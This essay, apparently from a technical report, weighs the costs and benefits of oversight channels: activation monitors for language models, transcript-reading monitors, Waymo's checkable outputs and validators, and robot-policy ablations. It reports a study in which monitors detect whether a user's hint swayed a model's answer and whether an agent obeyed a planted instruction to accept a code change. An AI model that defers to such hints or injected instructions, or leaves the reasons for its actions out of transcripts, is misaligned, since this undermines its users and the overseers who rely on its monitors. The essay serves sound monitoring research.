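The monitor catches 60 more problems, and reviewers still face about 10,000 false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what each problem costs. Suppose a missed problem does $1,000 of harm, an interaction is worth $1, and the channel lowers that value by 1 per cent. Training, labels and upkeep cost $5,000 a month. The first row of the next table shows this case, and the other rows change one or more assumptions.

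| Problem rate | Harm per missed problem | Performance lost | Harm avoided | Cost | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | 1% | $60,000 | $15,000 | +$45,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1,000 | 1% | $6,000 | $15,000 | −$9,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | 1% | $6,000 | $15,000 | −$9,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | 7% | $60,000 | $75,000 | −$15,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | 7% | $600,000 | $75,000 | +$525,000 |

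In the first case, the channel is worth keeping as long as it lowers performance by less than 5.5 per cent. If problems are ten times rarer, the limit falls to 0.1 per cent. The last row shows why developers might accept a large performance loss to catch very rare but severe problems. It also shows how much the acceptable loss depends on the estimate of harm, which is often a guess.

The table leaves out the cost of reviewing flags because it hardly changes, but at $5 per flag it comes to about $50,000 a month. Without the channel, the monitor avoids only $30,000 of harm, so the operator would do better to switch it off. With the channel, monitoring is worth about $25,000 a month after review costs. If the alternative is no monitoring, that is also the channel's value, and $45,000 overstates it.

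A better monitor may also be worth more with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. Suppose its scores for benign and problematic interactions follow normal distributions with equal spread. A stricter threshold that flags 0.1 per cent of benign interactions would still catch about 70 of the 100 problems. The operator would catch 20 fewer problems but save about $45,000 in reviews, doubling the net value of monitoring to about $50,000. Real scores may have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the engineer would have to check these estimates on held-out data.

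Upkeep can also determine whether the channel is worth keeping. If an update doubles the false-alarm rate from 1 to 2 per cent, as Shire and Kim saw in some routine updates, reviewers get another 10,000 flags and the $25,000 gain becomes a $25,000 loss. Resetting the threshold using stored benign examples would prevent most of that loss.

### Keeping oversight outside the system

An operator can often get the same information without relying on the trained system to preserve it, most simply by logging the raw sensor readings. For the tank, a separate program could compare the float's reading with the precise gauge's and raise an alarm when they differ too much.

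Because the float is so noisy, a single comparison with it would detect a stuck gauge that is off by one unit only about 6 per cent of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Averaging 25 readings raises the detection rate to about 99 per cent if the gap persists and the float's errors are independent. The controller loses no performance and needs no retraining.

The log is therefore a better choice than input dropout if the operator only wants to know that a gauge has stuck. It can't make the controller fall back on the float, so it improves robustness only if a person or another program takes over. It also records only the sensor readings, so it doesn't show what the controller inferred from them.

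For a language model, the nearest equivalent is to read the transcript, by hand or with a separate monitor model. The monitor doesn't depend on the first model's activations staying readable, but it costs far more to run than a probe, so an operator might send it only the cases where a probe is uncertain, as in the Gemini tests. A better reader doesn't help when the transcript omits the reason for an action.

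### Does a monitor need the original computation?

Activation monitors are attractive because a model's internal state might show things that its text doesn't. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a monitor gains from the exact computation that produced an answer.

Four language models read anecdotes from online forums and answered whether the writer was in the wrong, choosing between two possible answers without writing out any reasoning. Each model answered once without a hint and once after the user had suggested an answer. When a model gave the suggested answer, the monitor had to determine whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

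The monitor is a small LoRA added to the model and switched on only after the answer. It reads the stored computation and answers a yes-or-no question about the hint. Oldfield and colleagues tested whether it could read hidden information by adding a random vector, with a positive or negative sign, to one model's activations. Trained monitors could identify the sign, although the text gave no clue to it.

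The researchers then trained separate monitors on three altered versions of each conversation:

- **Paraphrased:** another model reworded the anecdote.
- **Serialized:** the text stayed the same, but the whole conversation went into a single user message.
- **System prompted:** the conversation stayed the same, but an added instruction described it as a replay.

Every monitor still had to predict what had happened in the original conversation. The table gives the AUC, averaged over five runs. The answer-margin baseline uses only how strongly the model preferred the suggested answer over the alternative, with no trained monitor.

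| Model | Original | Serialized | System prompted | Paraphrased | Answer margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Monitors achieved most of their performance without access to the original computation. Giving them access raised the AUC by 0.004 to 0.014 over the best altered version, but for Gemma-4-12B the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain included zero.

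In a second task, an agent decided whether to accept a change to a program after reading a planted instruction to accept it. The original computation added about 0.01 on both models tested. On Gemma-4-12B, the simple answer margin scored 0.82 and the trained monitor scored 0.80, though that difference is also uncertain.

An AUC increase of 0.014 may matter at a low false-alarm rate. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, raising the AUC from 0.956 to 0.970 raises recall at 1 per cent false alarms from about 53 to 63 per cent. The illustrative system would then catch about ten more problems each month. Oldfield and colleagues didn't measure recall at that threshold, so these figures only indicate how large the effect might be.

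The benefit was often larger on the harder examples, where paraphrasing the anecdote changed whether the hint made a difference. The answer margin's AUC was up to 0.275 lower on these examples than on the rest. An average over all examples can hide the cases where access to the original computation is most useful.

The study is weaker evidence for reading only the transcript than it may seem, because even the monitors without access to the original computation read the same model's activations while it processed nearly the same conversation. The study doesn't include a separate model that sees only the text.

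The result does support a less expensive way to collect activations. Oldfield and colleagues' "original" condition reconstructs activations by running the exact recorded tokens through the model again. Monitors trained on these reconstructions performed almost identically to monitors trained on the live computation. An operator who keeps the model and stores exact transcripts, including the formatting, could rebuild the activations later, and only for conversations that need checking. This method can't stop a harmful answer while the model is writing it. The tests used one-token answers, so results may differ on long tasks.

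### Auxiliary outputs in self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars have to decide how much of a trained system to keep in a form that other software can check. A pure end-to-end system turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo also trains its system end to end, but keeps explicit outputs alongside the learned representations. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists these outputs as objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout.

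Waymo gives three uses for these outputs. The car uses them to check correctness and safety as it drives, the simulator uses them to build realistic scenes, and they provide feedback that engineers can verify during evaluation and reinforcement learning. Some of their value therefore comes during development, before any car has a fault to detect.

The car also has a separate validation layer. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo thus combines a preserved channel with oversight outside the driving model. This combination helps because a program can check a path against a list of objects much more easily than against thousands of unlabelled activations.

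The encoder that supplies the driving model with its view of the scene also produces the list of objects, so if it misses a cyclist, the cyclist may be missing from both the plan and the list. A validator that relied only on this list would then approve the path. Comparing the list with raw lidar or radar readings could catch the error. The same concern applies to Waymo's Critic, a model that looks for poor driving in the logs, because Waymo builds it from the same foundation model as the driver.

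Neither of Waymo's posts compares the system with and without the explicit outputs, so they don't show how large the outputs' drawbacks are or how many errors they catch. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai says that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. He was defending Waymo's approach against competitors such as Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

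Developers may also train auxiliary outputs purely to improve driving. Wayve's *Learned urban driving* (2019) describes heads that labelled the parts of the scene, estimated depth and predicted motion. Wayve used them to make the visual features more robust and to learn from only 30 hours of driving data. If such heads improve the main task, $c$ is negative, and a developer that keeps them after training can also use their outputs as checks without sacrificing performance on the main task.

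A developer can add some checks without changing the driving model. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (2021) proposes surrounding a learned driving model with interpretable methods that each prevent a specific harmful failure. These methods can't replace the model's general judgement.

Engineers can also diagnose some faults in a driving model after it has been trained. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) extracted interpretable concepts from trained end-to-end models and changed those concepts to correct bad decisions. They report that this improved driving. Motional, another self-driving company, worked with MIT to test explanations of a learned planner in a real car around Las Vegas, with a safety operator at the wheel. This work suggests that an engineer should credit a trained-in output only with the time it saves beyond what such tools already save, not with all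 of $D$.

### An input that looked unnecessary

All these calculations need an estimate of what the channel contributes, and an estimate from recorded data can be badly wrong. In *Let It Be Simple*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a clear example while studying robot policies in simulation. Their policy receives camera images, a written instruction and the state of the robot's arm. They removed one input at a time and measured success on four sets of tasks, with 500 attempts per set.

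| Input removed | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.4% | 99.6% | 96.8% | 85.2% |
| Image | 82.2% | 96.0% | 85.4% | 31.8% |
| Wrist camera | 92.2% | 96.4% | 88.0% | 53.2% |
| Instruction | 82.0% | 97.2% | 8.8% | 55.2% |
| Arm state | 33.8% | 18.2% | 44.0% | 2.0% |

The arm state had seemed unnecessary in an *open-loop* test on recorded demonstrations, where the policy predicts the next movement from each recorded situation but its predictions don't affect the situations that follow. Without the arm state, its error was 0.93 to 1.03 times the full policy's. The scenes are so regular that the policy can mostly infer the arm's position from the images.

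In *closed loop*, where a policy's own movements determine what it sees next, the policy without arm state failed at most tasks. To test whether the missing input was responsible, Chen and colleagues saved the exact state of the simulation during that policy's failed attempts at the Object tasks. They then ran each policy from these saved states, 36 times from before the grasp and 36 times from the grasp itself. The full policy recovered in 94.4 per cent of runs from before the grasp and 91.7 per cent of runs from the grasp, while the policy without arm state recovered in 5.6 per cent of each.

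The 5.6 per cent figure slightly overstates that policy's weakness, because the researchers chose situations from which it had already failed. Starting from points in the full policy's successful attempts, it succeeded in 38.9 per cent of continuations before the grasp and 50.0 per cent at the grasp, while the full policy always succeeded. The 36 continuations also come from only 18 saved situations. These details are far from enough to explain the gap.

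Two policies can perform equally well on recordings but very differently in use. Suppose each movement adds a random error of size 1 to the arm's position. One policy corrects half of the accumulated error at every step, and the other corrects none. After 100 steps, the typical error is about 1.15 for the first and 10 for the second. On recordings, both have an error of 1, because every prediction starts from the demonstrator's position and there is no accumulated error to correct.

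Chen and colleagues suspect instead that the arm state helps less by adding information than by presenting it in a form that is easy to learn from, which helps the policy once it leaves the demonstrated path. Under either explanation, an engineer who relied on the open-loop test would have concluded that the input was almost useless, even though removing it lowered success on the Object tasks by 81 points.

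Developers of self-driving cars have run into the same problem. Wayve wrote in 2019 that researchers considered open-loop measures poor indicators of closed-loop performance. Waymo considers replaying recorded drives insufficient because the other cars in a recording don't react to the car being tested.

An input can also hurt performance in closed-loop tests. In the SLA study, robots did better after training that sometimes hid their state, although other changes contributed to the improvement. Engineers therefore have to test each system, including how it behaves after a mistake.

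An oversight channel needs a similar test, because ordinary recordings contain few of the problems it is meant to reveal. The engineer can plant faults, such as a stuck gauge or a hidden instruction, and run the whole process, including the people who review the flags, with and without the channel. If the channel raises recall from 30 to 90 per cent, 20 planted faults would usually be enough to show it, with about 6 caught without the channel and 18 with it. Reliably detecting a rise from 85 to 90 per cent would take about 700 faults in each run.
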